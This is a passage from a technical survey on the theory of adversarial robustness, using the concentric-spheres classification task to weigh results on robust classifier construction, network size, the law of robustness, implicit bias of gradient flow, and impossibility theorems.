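A more general approach can start with any accurate classifier f. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* randomly divides the space into cells whose diameter is no larger than the gap between the classes. The new classifier gives every point in a cell the label that f gives to most of the data there. A cell this small contains data from only one class, so its label is wrong only if f mislabels at least half of that data, which means the natural error at most doubles.

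Inside a cell the answer is constant, so a perturbation can do harm only by crossing a wall. The random placement of the walls limits how often an input is close to one. For the spheres the paper obtains

adv(ε) ≤ 2μ(E) + O(εn)

where E is the error set of f. For a given adversarial error, the guaranteed radius thus shrinks like 1/n. The constants make this worse. With those in the proof, keeping the second term at 1 percent for n = 500 allows a radius of only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A cell would also contain less than one part in 10²⁶⁵ of the inner sphere, so nobody could estimate the vote by drawing random inputs and waiting for some to land in it.

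The paper compares the method with the best classifier that makes at least as many errors as f, which excludes the norm rule and favors the method. The best possible radius shrinks like 1/√n and the method's shrinks like 1/n, so the method's radius is smaller by a further factor of order √n. The paper concludes that the best radius also shrinks like 1/n because it assumes that expanding a spherical cap by ε multiplies its probability by about (1 + ε)ⁿ. Caps near the equator grow much more slowly than that. At n = 500, a cap that covers 1 percent of the sphere must expand by 0.104 to cover half of it, while the paper's approximation gives 0.008.

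The construction is more useful for data on a low-dimensional surface, where the dimension of the surface replaces n in the bound. For the spheres, it shows that an accurate classifier contains enough information in principle to build a robust one, but the radius within which the new classifier is robust is far too small to matter.

### When only complex classifiers are robust

A robust classifier for the spheres can be very simple. However, in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs some tasks in which every simple classifier is fragile, although a more complex one is robust.

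In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The simple classifiers are linear. The sign of the sum of all the coordinates predicts the label with an error that falls exponentially in n. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2000 in the right direction and has a standard deviation of about 316. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to one half can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has an adversarial error above some fixed constant for every n. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding undoes any such attack.

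Rounding is only a small step beyond a linear rule, but no such simple change makes a classifier robust on the second task. Its input is a random string of bits plus one extra coordinate, whose small value reveals the label. The label is also a function of the bits, but computing that function takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier reads the extra coordinate and makes no errors. An attacker can erase that coordinate, and the classifier then has to compute the hard function. A robust classifier exists, but every fast classifier does little better than guessing under attack.

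Nakkiran measures a perturbation by its largest change in any coordinate, and the choice of measure also matters on the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the decision boundary that is safest under this measure with the one that is safest under Euclidean distance. The Euclidean boundary is the sphere halfway between the two data spheres. The other boundary comes within a distance of order 1/√n of the inner sphere near the coordinate axes. For radii 1 and 1.3 and n = 500, that distance is about 0.033, compared with 0.15 for the halfway sphere. A model class may therefore contain an ideal classifier for one kind of attack but not for another.

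On the spheres, the closest match to Nakkiran's first task is the quadratic network with too few hidden units, which can be highly accurate but always makes some errors. His second task has no counterpart on the spheres, because computing a norm takes only n multiplications and a sum.

How simple a rule is also depends on the model class. The norm is a single number, but a ReLU network needs thousands of units to approximate it by the construction above. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that networks trained to fit their data favour simple features and neglect complex robust ones. If the data become harder to fit once perturbations are included, the network may end up fragile. This could apply to ReLU networks on the spheres, even though the robust rule has a simple formula. However, the argument concerns which solution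 training tends to find, so it does not show that no ReLU network can solve the spheres robustly.

### How large a robust network must be

Robustness around the training points is a different goal from robustness around fresh inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that the second can require a vastly larger network.

For the first goal, they assume N training points whose classes are a fixed distance apart, and a perturbation radius below a quarter of that distance. A ReLU network with on the order of N × n weights, up to logarithmic factors, can then correctly label every training point and its whole neighbourhood. They also show that some data sets require at least on the order of √(Nn) weights.

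*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) refines these bounds with a ratio ρ, the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between training points with different labels. When ρ is extremely small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. It takes more as ρ grows, and for some data sets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² × min(N − 1, n) units.

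This requirement is modest for the spheres. With 1000 training points on each sphere at n = 500, the closest pair with different labels is typically about 1.46 apart. A perturbation radius of 0.15 then gives ρ ≈ 0.2, and the bound requires only about 21 units. Even with ρ close to 1, it would require no more than 500, half the width of the smaller ReLU network. The bound comes from specially constructed data sets, so the spheres may need fewer units than this.

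Robust fitting is a weak goal in high dimensions. Neighbourhoods of radius 0.15 around the training points cover almost none of each sphere, so a network could achieve this goal and still make errors close to most new inputs.

For fresh inputs, Li and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound on the size of a robust network, even when the classes are linearly separable. They arbitrarily label a grid of points in the first n − 1 coordinates, then set the last coordinate slightly above one half for one label and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier can label every unperturbed point correctly using only the last coordinate. But a small perturbation can remove this difference, so a robust network must encode the label of nearly every grid point. Because the grid has exponentially many points, some labellings require an exponentially large network. The construction resembles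 Nakkiran's second task, with arbitrary labels in place of a hard function.

The theorem's assumptions allow any well-separated classes, but it proves only that some of them are hard. The concentric spheres, which are separated by 0.3, are not among them. The ReLU construction above needs only on the order of n·log n units as the dimension n grows, because the smallest knot must shrink like 1/√n and the number of knots per coordinate grows logarithmically. The network also does not need to grow with N, because it classifies every point of both spheres correctly.

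Li and colleagues also study data on a surface of k dimensions, where k replaces n in the exponent, up to a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. This barely reduces the exponent for the spheres, where k is n − 1. Their matching lower bound applies to suitably chosen sets on a single surface, such as differently labelled patches of one sphere. In the two-spheres task, all points on a sphere have the same label, so a model has no such pattern to memorise.

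Their suggestion that robust generalisation is hard because practical models lack expressive power does not explain the eight-layer network's errors on the spheres, though it may be right for other data.

### Predicting from outside the class

Even if a class contains a robust classifier, a learner restricted to that class may fail to find one. A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the class being learned, and improper if it may return a classifier outside it. Proper learning is enough for ordinary classification whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.

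Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that this fails for adversarial error. They construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any amount of data, even though the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial error.

In the construction, each classifier makes mistakes in the neighbourhoods of certain points, and no two classifiers share a mistake, which keeps the VC dimension low. A training sample shows which classifiers make no mistakes around the sampled points, but not which make none elsewhere. For any sample size, the class includes cases in which a proper learner has an adversarial error above one eighth with probability at least one seventh. A majority vote avoids this problem because at most one voter is wrong wherever a mistake occurs.

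Their positive result uses the same idea. The learner fits classifiers robustly to many small parts of the training set and combines them by a majority vote, which need not belong to the original class. This works for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, provided the learner can find robust fits. The number of examples needed is roughly

v · v* / η

up to logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension, v* is the same quantity with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, and η is the target adversarial error. In the worst case v* is exponential in v. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) presents the result as a challenge to the usual practice of choosing a class and minimising the adversarial error on the training set within it.

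The theorem proves that some classes require improper learning, but not that ReLU or quadratic networks are among them. Proper learning works for norm thresholds. The ellipsoids of the quadratic network have a VC dimension of at most about 125,000 at n = 500, and v* is of a similar order. The formula then gives around 10¹⁰/η examples for a learner that can fit ellipsoids robustly to its samples.

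Combining classifiers could also help on the spheres without any robust fitting. One could average the outputs of about 25 copies of the ellipsoid from the earlier example, which has half its coefficients at 0.296 and half at 1.296, rotating each copy independently at random. By a standard result on sums of randomly rotated matrices, the coefficients of the average lie between about 0.60 and 0.99, inside the permitted range, so the combined classifier makes no errors. This is again a calculation made here, not an experiment. Networks trained on the same data might have errors in some of the same directions, and averaging would not remove those errors.

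## Why overparametrized networks can miss a robust solution

The eight-layer ReLU network that Gilmer and colleagues trained could have represented a perfect classifier, but training did not find one. Extra parameters could help because they make room for smoother functions, which change more slowly as the input changes, but they could also hurt because they leave more of the outcome to the training method.

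### The law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason to want more parameters. Their universal law of robustness relates the size of a network to its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network outputs +1 or −1 at a training point, the output's sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L of that point, so a small L guarantees robustness there.

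Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves the law with explicit constants. There are N training points in n dimensions, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are noisy: even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of σ², the noise level. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t

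Pr[|f(x) − E f| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp(−nt²/(2cL²))

where E f is the average of f and c is a constant. Uniform points on a sphere have this property. Now take any function from a class with p parameters of bounded size, and suppose its average squared training error is at most σ² − Δ. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

L ≳ Δ·√(Nn/p)

Keeping L constant therefore requires about Nn parameters, which is n times the roughly N parameters needed just to fit the labels. The proof has three steps.

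1. A function that fits the labels better than the noise level has fitted some of the noise. Let zᵢ be the noise in the i-th label. Expanding the squared error shows that the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) must be at least about Δ/2.
2. This is very unlikely for any one function chosen in advance. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) differs from its average by only about L/√n, and the noise is as likely to push the sum up as down. The chance of reaching Δ/2 is therefore about exp(−Δ²Nn/L²), with a constant in the exponent.
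3. A class with p bounded parameters contains about e^p functions that differ noticeably, again up to a logarithm in the exponent. One of them can fit the noise only if p is at least about Δ²Nn/L². Solving for L gives the law.

The factor n comes from concentration of measure, which also puts rare errors close to typical inputs. The second step also implies that a function with a small L is almost constant on new inputs from such a distribution, so it can fit noisy labels only by rising or falling in a small region around each training point. The law is about fitting the training data smoothly, which is a different goal from classifying new data robustly.

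One numerical example has N = 100,000 random points on one sphere with n = 500, each labeled +1 or −1 by coin flip. An exact fit has Δ = 1. The table sets all constants and logarithms to 1.

| Parameters p | √(Nn/p) | Largest radius that L could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 million (two hidden layers of 1000) | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 29 million (eight hidden layers of 2000) | 1.3 | 0.76 |

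The last row is too optimistic. The closest two points with opposite labels are typically about 1.2 apart, so no function that fits them can have L below about 1.7, however many parameters it has. The table also overstates what the theorem proves, because Peter's explicit constant makes the bound more than 500 times smaller. With that constant, the bound in this example would rule out L = 1 only for classes with fewer than about 50 parameters. The law is much more informative about how the required size grows with N and n than about any particular network.

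### The spheres have no label noise

An input's length determines its label on the concentric spheres, so σ² is zero. Training error cannot be below zero, so the law gives no bound.

The norm rule shows that the conclusion would be false there. The function (‖x‖ − 1.15)/0.15 equals −1 on the inner sphere and +1 on the outer one. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, which is the smallest possible for these outputs because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. The function has two parameters and fits any number of training points. With p = 2, n = 500 and N = 100,000, the formula would give an L of about 5,000.

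Even with noisy labels, the law gives only a necessary condition. Having Nn parameters removes one obstacle to a smooth fit, but training may still produce a steep one.

### Other weights, data and measures of robustness

For a two-layer network with m hidden units, p is about mn, so the bound becomes √(N/m) and a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per training point. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this bound for weights of any size. The 2021 proof needs bounded weights because its third step counts parameter settings. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this restriction is unavoidable for three-layer networks by constructing some with unbounded weights that violate the law.

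Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that two-layer networks do not need the restriction, for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight segments. For ReLU networks, with constants c₀ and C₀,

L ≥ c₀Δ·√(N / ((m + 1)·log(C₀(m + 1)Nn/Δ)))

This holds with high probability for Gaussian inputs and for uniform points on a sphere in three or more dimensions. The proof counts functions instead of parameter settings. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat surface, where the slope jumps. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, because near most points on one surface, all the other units are linear. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump by more than 2L, so L limits the effective size of every unit, however large the original weights are.

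The argument depends on kinks and does not extend directly to smooth activations. Shmalo also constructs a ReLU network of width 2N that fits well-separated high-dimensional data with a constant L, so one unit per training point is the right order of magnitude for the width.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption. It proves a bound of order √(N/p), without the factor n, for arbitrary bounded data and bounded parameters. It also proves a bound of order N^(1/n) that does not depend on p. With n = 500 and N = 100,000, this second bound is about 1.02 before constants, which is very weak.

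Peter's extension covers distributions that concentrate less strongly than a Gaussian. These include log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as products of Laplace distributions. For general log-concave data, the bound is weaker by a factor of √(log n), but a proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture announced in 2026 removes this factor. The original rate holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61N.

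Above that size the guarantee weakens, and Peter constructs a log-concave example in which this weakening actually occurs. This affects the networks that the law is supposed to explain, because Nn is far larger than 61N when n = 500. The weaker bound requires only about N√n parameters for a constant L, which is 2.2 million instead of 50 million in the example above. A single sphere satisfies isoperimetry, so the original rate applies there.

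The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. Doubling a network's output doubles L without changing a single label, and one steep region determines L even if no typical input is near it. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average distance S from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which plays the role of the number of parameters. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class has a natural error of at least Δ, and that another fits the training data with an error at least Δ below that optimum. If p ≥ N and N is large enough, then up to constants

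S ≲ max{(1/Δ)·√(p/(Nn)), √(ln(1/Δ)/n)}

When p is close to N, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√n. A larger distance again takes up to Nn parameters. But on a single isoperimetric distribution, if each label covers a fair share of the inputs, concentration of measure puts the boundary within about 1/√n of most inputs, however large p is. Only a classifier that gives almost every input the same label can do better. The framework also extends to mixtures of such distributions, which avoid this limit. The two spheres are such a mixture, and the norm rule keeps a distance of 0.15 on them.

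The condition on the best classifier can hold without label noise if the class is too small to contain a perfect classifier. On the spheres, quadratic networks with fewer than n hidden units form such a class. However, their best error can be about 10⁻¹⁴, and the theorem requires N to be at least of order 1/Δ², or 10²⁸ training points. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance increased with network width and correlated with test performance. Larger networks were therefore more robust in these experiments, though the correlation does not show that size was the cause.

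Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to adversarial error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a simple comparison. If a function has average squared training error T, a perturbation of size ε can raise its average training loss to at most (√T + Lε)². On new data its loss is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

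σ² − (√T + Lε)²

A smooth function that has fitted noise thus does worse on new data than on its training set, with or without an attack. From this gap they derive a lower bound on L of order N^(1/n), the same as Wu, Huang and Zhang's. For functions with a small loss, their bound also depends on the perturbation radius. When the labels are noiseless, as on the spheres, σ² is zero and the gap bound is trivial.

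### Gradient flow and the cost of large biases

As with the quadratic network, a network that classifies its whole training set correctly can keep lowering its logistic loss by scaling up its weights, so only the direction in which they grow affects the labels. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, characterized this direction for networks such as two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. It satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as KKT conditions, of the problem

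minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

where θ contains all the weights and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. This preference for small weights is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well. For a linear classifier, the solution is the boundary farthest from the training points, so one might expect robust networks as well.

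Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the opposite can happen with two-layer ReLU networks. They assume inputs of length √n that are nearly at right angles to each other, with a fixed share of each label. If M is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| for two different training points, the theorem requires

N ≤ (n + 1)/(3(M + 1))

A robust network exists for such data. It has one hidden unit per training point, each with a bias so negative that the unit responds only near its own point. Changing the network's label for a training point then requires a perturbation at least about a quarter as long as the input.

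The simplest example has N = n training points, one on each coordinate axis, half of them with each label. In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/n and bias −1, so its input is 1 at xⱼ and −1 at every other training point, where it is switched off. A second network uses weights xⱼ/n and no biases. It fits the data just as well, but at each training point, every unit except that point's own is exactly at the threshold for switching on. A small step from a training point towards all the points with the opposite label therefore activates half of the units at once.

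At n = 500 the inputs have length 22.4. No perturbation shorter than 11.2 changes the robust network's output, while one of length 2.8 changes the fragile network's output from 1 to −1. Minimizing the size of the weights nevertheless favors the fragile network. When weight is shifted between the layers to minimize the sum of squared weights and biases without changing the function, the sum is about 1,004 for the robust network and 45 for the fragile one. Merging the fragile network's 250 units for each label into a single unit reduces its sum to 2.8, and the same perturbation still changes the output. The robust network's units cannot be merged because each has to respond to a different point.

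The general theorem covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width and starting weights. A single vector z, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, changes the network's label for every training point when subtracted from the positive points or added to the negative ones. Its length is at most of order √(n/N), or 1/√N times the inputs' length. Because z depends only on the training data, it works on every network that gradient flow could reach.

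The main step in the proof uses the form that the KKT conditions give to each hidden unit. Its weights and bias are

wⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ

with the same coefficients aᵢⱼ in both sums. A training point with coefficient a adds a to the bias, but adds an to the unit's input at that point, because ‖xᵢ‖² = n. The biases are therefore too small to keep units switched off away from their own points, as the robust network does. Now move a positive training point along −z. The units that vote for its label gain nothing. The units that vote against it may start slightly below their threshold, but the first part of the move lifts them all to it, and the rest pushes their combined output up by at least 2.

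For inputs rescaled to length 1, the trained network's output changes by 2 over a distance of order 1/√N, so its slope is at least of order √N. The law of robustness for two-layer networks requires a slope that steep only when the network has a handful of hidden units. With N or more units, a constant slope is possible, but the implicit bias of gradient flow leads to the steeper network instead.

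The condition on N limits the theorem to about √n/log n examples for random points on a sphere, and at n = 500 the exact condition allows only about four. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger sets, with n from 100 to 1000 and N up to n^1.5, or about 32,000 points. They trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Perturbations much shorter than √n along one direction still changed the labels of all the points whose outputs were closest to the decision boundary, and these points made up at least 92 percent of the training set. Varying the network width from 100 to 8000 with N = n made almost no difference.

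These experiments used random labels, so there was no rule to learn and no meaningful natural error. Like the theorem, they concern robustness only around training points.

### A small natural error with a large adversarial error

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to new inputs. Its data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √n and are nearly at right angles to each other, and each point is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The labels contain no noise. The number of clusters and the overlap between their centres must both be small enough compared with n.

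With about k·ln²(n) training points, roughly enough to include all k clusters, any two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a small natural error, however many surplus parameters it has. But if there are many clusters and each label covers a fixed share of them, a single perturbation changes the label the network gives to almost every new input. This perturbation is proportional to the difference between the sums of the positive and negative cluster centres, and its length is at most of order √(n/k). When k is about √n, that bound is around n^(1/4), far below the inputs' length of √n.

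The same data admit a robust network of width k, with one unit per cluster, whose answer changes only under a perturbation longer than √n/8. Near a typical input only one unit is active, so the output depends on the direction of one cluster. The proof shows that the trained network's output instead depends on the directions of all k clusters at once, like that of the linear classifier with weights Σ yⱼμⱼ/n, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. Small changes along these directions then add up, much as they did in Nakkiran's first task.

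Frei and colleagues contrast this with the law of robustness, under which too few parameters can make a smooth fit impossible. Adding parameters doesn't remove the bias of gradient flow. If the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√n, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels new points correctly and withstands perturbations of order √n, so the fragility does not come from the data alone.

This theorem is the closest theoretical counterpart to what Gilmer and colleagues observed. In both cases, a robust network exists, but training finds an accurate network that has errors close to almost every input. However, the theorem describes the limit of very large n. For σ = 1 and two clusters with perpendicular centres, its stated assumption holds only when n is above a million.

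### Changing what training prefers

A different activation function could change the bias. Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version on the same kind of clustered data. Hidden units then tend to align with the centres of individual clusters, as in the robust network that Frei and colleagues construct by hand. The resulting classifier is accurate on clean data and withstands attacks of constant radius, while the ordinary ReLU network fails at a small radius. In tests on real data sets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

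So the failure on clusters is specific to a combination of data, architecture and training method. But the right activation is not always enough. The quadratic network's squared units suit the spheres task exactly, yet when it was trained on a fixed training set, it moved away from a perfect starting point while its average loss fell.

Gradient descent may also promote robustness in some respects. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Li and co-authors that gradient descent is biased towards classifiers with few connected decision regions, which Von Berg and colleagues treat as a rough sign that points lie far from the boundary. The two tendencies can coexist, because a region can be connected and still have a boundary close to most of its points.

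### When more parameters help and when they hurt

In 2023, Bombari and co-authors compared two simplified models of large networks. A random features model fixes its first layer at random and trains only the output weights. According to Peter, such models remained fragile by Bombari and co-authors' measure of sensitivity, however overparametrized they were. Neural tangent kernel models, which replace a network by its linear approximation around the starting weights, satisfied the law once p reached about Nn, if the activation was an even function.

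Additional parameters may still be harmful with adversarial training. Hassani and Javanmard analysed adversarial training for random features regression in 2024 and called overparametrization a "curse" in their paper's title.

An exact analysis of linear classification gives a more mixed answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the label depends on a score w*·x and allow only perturbations that leave this score unchanged. An on-sphere perturbation follows the same idea, with the norm as the score. Let ŵ be the learned weights and ŵ⊥ the part of them at right angles to w*. A Euclidean perturbation of length ε can change the prediction while preserving the score exactly when

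ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

Even a well-aligned classifier can be vulnerable. With n = 500, Gaussian inputs of length about 1, noiseless labels and a correlation of 0.99 between ŵ and w*, the natural error is 4.5 percent, but 36 percent of inputs have a score-preserving perturbation of length 0.15 that changes the prediction. With finite data, even the best estimator of w* is slightly misaligned in this setting, so some vulnerability always remains. On the spheres, by contrast, a learner can remove every error without estimating any parameter exactly, because a range of ellipsoids separates the spheres perfectly.

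In the model used to study the number of parameters, the true score depends on n hidden coordinates, and the learner sees p noisy features, with one weight per feature. The learner uses robust training with optimally tuned settings, and N, n and p grow in proportion. Over a moderate range of p/N, adding features lowered the consistent robust error, which includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong even before the attack. It slightly raised the consistent boundary error, which counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. Both trends reverse in the limit of extremely many features.

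The reversal comes from the natural error, which is exactly the difference between the two rates. As p grows with N/n fixed, the learned weights lose their correlation with the true score and the natural error approaches one half. The boundary error falls because the classifier gets fewer inputs right before any attack, so the fall does not mean the classifier is safer. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same data showed the same qualitative trends as the linear one. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that such reversals may explain why experiments on large networks have led to contradictory conclusions about overparametrization.

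### What separates these theorems from the spheres

None of these results applies directly to the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues. They differ in where they measure robustness, and each relies on a property that the spheres lack.

| Result | What it concerns | Property missing on the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Law of robustness, with the extensions by Shmalo and Peter | Smoothness of functions that fit the training points | Noisy labels |
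| von Berg and colleagues | Average distance to the boundary for new inputs | A best achievable error well above zero |
| Vardi and colleagues | Training points | Few, nearly perpendicular inputs of length √n |
| Frei and colleagues | New inputs | Separate clusters, which a linear rule can classify |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | New inputs | A linear score that finite data cannot determine exactly |

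The proofs about gradient flow rely on inputs of length √n, but points on the spheres have length 1 or 1.3. A training point therefore adds about as much to a unit's bias as to its weighted input at that point. The biases can then be large enough to switch units off, so the main step of the proof fails. The attack also has no obvious counterpart on the spheres. For clustered data, the perturbation points from the centres of one class to those of the other, but both spheres have the same centre.

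The KKT conditions also describe the end of a training process that minimizes the loss on a fixed training set. The main ReLU network was trained on 50 million points, each used once, with batch normalisation and the Adam method, so it never went through that process. The conditions are more relevant to the networks trained on fixed sets of 1,000 to 100,000 points, although those networks did not meet the other assumptions.

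The most direct evidence on how network size affects robustness in the spheres task is still the comparison of 60 models. At a given natural error, the ReLU network with 29 million parameters was about as robust as the much smaller quadratic network. Hidden units beyond the n that the quadratic network needs do not enlarge the set of functions it can represent.

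## When the obstacle is the distribution, the data or the computing time

The theorems about gradient flow describe tasks on which a better training method would succeed. On other tasks every training method fails, because no robust classifier exists or because finding or running one takes too much data or time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, sort tasks into five "worlds":

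1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them take too long to run.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but learning one takes too many examples.
4. A modest number of examples is enough, but learning from them takes too long.
5. A learner can find a fast robust classifier from few examples in reasonable time, although perhaps nobody has discovered how.

Four of these match the list by Bubeck and colleagues discussed earlier. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) added the second in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, after noticing that a classifier can be easy to describe but intractable to compute.

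In this scheme, a robust classifier must withstand the attack on about 99 percent of inputs, and "too long" means longer than any fixed power of n. The definitions therefore apply to families of tasks with growing n, and an algorithm that counts as fast may still be too slow to use.

### No robust classifier exists

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth function g generates the data by turning a latent vector z of k independent standard normal numbers into an input g(z). In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L.

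Any classifier divides the inputs into one region per label, and each region corresponds to a set of latent vectors. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a set with probability Φ(a) grows to at least Φ(a + t) when one adds every point within t of it. Let qᵢ be the share of inputs with label i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − qᵢ). Applying the inequality to the latent vectors with any other label gives

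Pr[an input within ε has a different label] ≥ Σ [Φ(aᵢ + ε/L) − Φ(aᵢ)]

With two equally common labels, at least 68 percent of inputs are within L of a change of label, and at least 95 percent are within 2L. With ten, the figures are 89 percent and more than 99 percent. If we scale the inputs to the typical length of the latent vectors, which is about √k, then for k = 10,000 and L = 1 a perturbation of length 2 is only 2 percent of the length of a typical input.

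The bound is exact if g stretches all distances by the same factor and a flat surface separates two labels in the latent space. A classifier is much more fragile if its labels form many small regions. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that colours the latent space like a chessboard with squares of side 1. At k = 100, more than 99 percent of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a different label, compared with 4 percent for a flat boundary through the centre.

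The theorem covers any change of label, whether or not it is an error. It also applies to the true labels, so on such data most inputs must be close to an input that truly belongs to another class. A perfect classifier would still have no adversarial error under the error-region definition. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, a smooth generator with a very high latent dimension cannot be a good model of natural images. Bubeck and colleagues likewise suggest that the L needed to fit real images may be too large for the bound to matter.

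Shafahi and co-authors prove a related result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* for inputs whose n coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, such as the brightness values of pixels. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in this cube, where an even spread has density 1. Suppose the classifier gives the label of that class to at most half of the cube. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

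1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the lemma behind it supports only π.

The proof reduces the problem on the cube to one about Gaussian data. Applying the standard normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector produces a uniform point in the cube, and this map has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The isoperimetric inequality then shows that the points farther than ε from every point with a different label fill a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If a class has density at most U, the probability that a point drawn from it lies in this region is at most U times that bound.

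For a class that is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.3 percent of its members are either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. When n = 500, two random points in the cube are typically 9.1 apart, so a perturbation of length 1 is comparatively small.

### How high density empties the bound

The bound gives no information until πε² is close to ln U. If U grows exponentially with n, then ln U is proportional to n, and the smallest ε for which the bound guarantees anything grows like √n. The diagonal of the cube also grows like √n, so this ε never becomes small relative to the diagonal.

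Suppose one class is uniform on the points whose coordinates are all below 0.4, and the other on those whose coordinates are all above 0.6. Each class fills a fraction 0.4ⁿ of the cube, so U is 2.5ⁿ. At n = 500, the bound gives no information for any ε below about 12, although two members of the same class are typically only 3.7 apart. There is a robust classifier, which compares the sum of the coordinates with 250 and is correct under any perturbation shorter than 2.2.

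Shafahi and co-authors make the same point with images of handwritten digits. They replace every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies n by b² and the length of each image by b. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier also grows by a factor of exactly b. A classifier for large images can handle small ones after enlarging them, and a classifier for small images can handle large ones after averaging each block. The higher density therefore cancels the effect of the higher dimension, and the limit on robustness relative to the length of an image stays the same at every resolution.

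*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reports a similar pattern for the best possible classifier on data with few latent variables. As the input dimension n grew relative to the number of latent variables k, the share of inputs near that classifier's boundary fell towards zero. In one example, with models fitted to images of zeros and sixes (n = 784), an attack had to reach length 22.6 for k = 1, 11 for k = 10 and 7 for k = 100.

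Neither theorem limits robustness on the concentric spheres. A generator that produces both spheres has to jump from one to the other, so nearby latent vectors can give inputs 0.3 apart. The general theorem allows such jumps, but its bound is then zero for every ε below 0.3. The bound covers only perturbed inputs that the generator could have produced. For other perturbations, Fawzi and colleagues show that giving each input the label of its nearest data point preserves at least half of the robustness. On the spheres, this method is the norm rule, which withstands perturbations smaller than 0.15, half the gap between the spheres.

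The cube theorem is vacuous for the spheres because they have no volume, which makes U infinite. Thickening them would not help. Even if we shrank the outer sphere to fit inside the cube and filled it in completely, the bound at n = 500 would still be vacuous for every ε below about 19, and the diameter of the ball is only 1. The same paper has a theorem for classes on a single sphere, but it requires a class whose label covers at most half of that sphere. The norm rule gives the whole inner sphere one label, so it doesn't meet this condition.

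### Robust classifiers that take too long to run

Degwekar and colleagues build a task of this kind from a function g that takes a string of bits x and returns a single bit. The function must be so hard that no fast algorithm predicts g(x) noticeably better than a coin flip. Each input consists of the label and a coded message:

- label 0: (0, Encode(x, g(x)))
- label 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x)))

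Encode is an error-correcting code with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the message after an attacker flips up to an eighth of the encoded bits.

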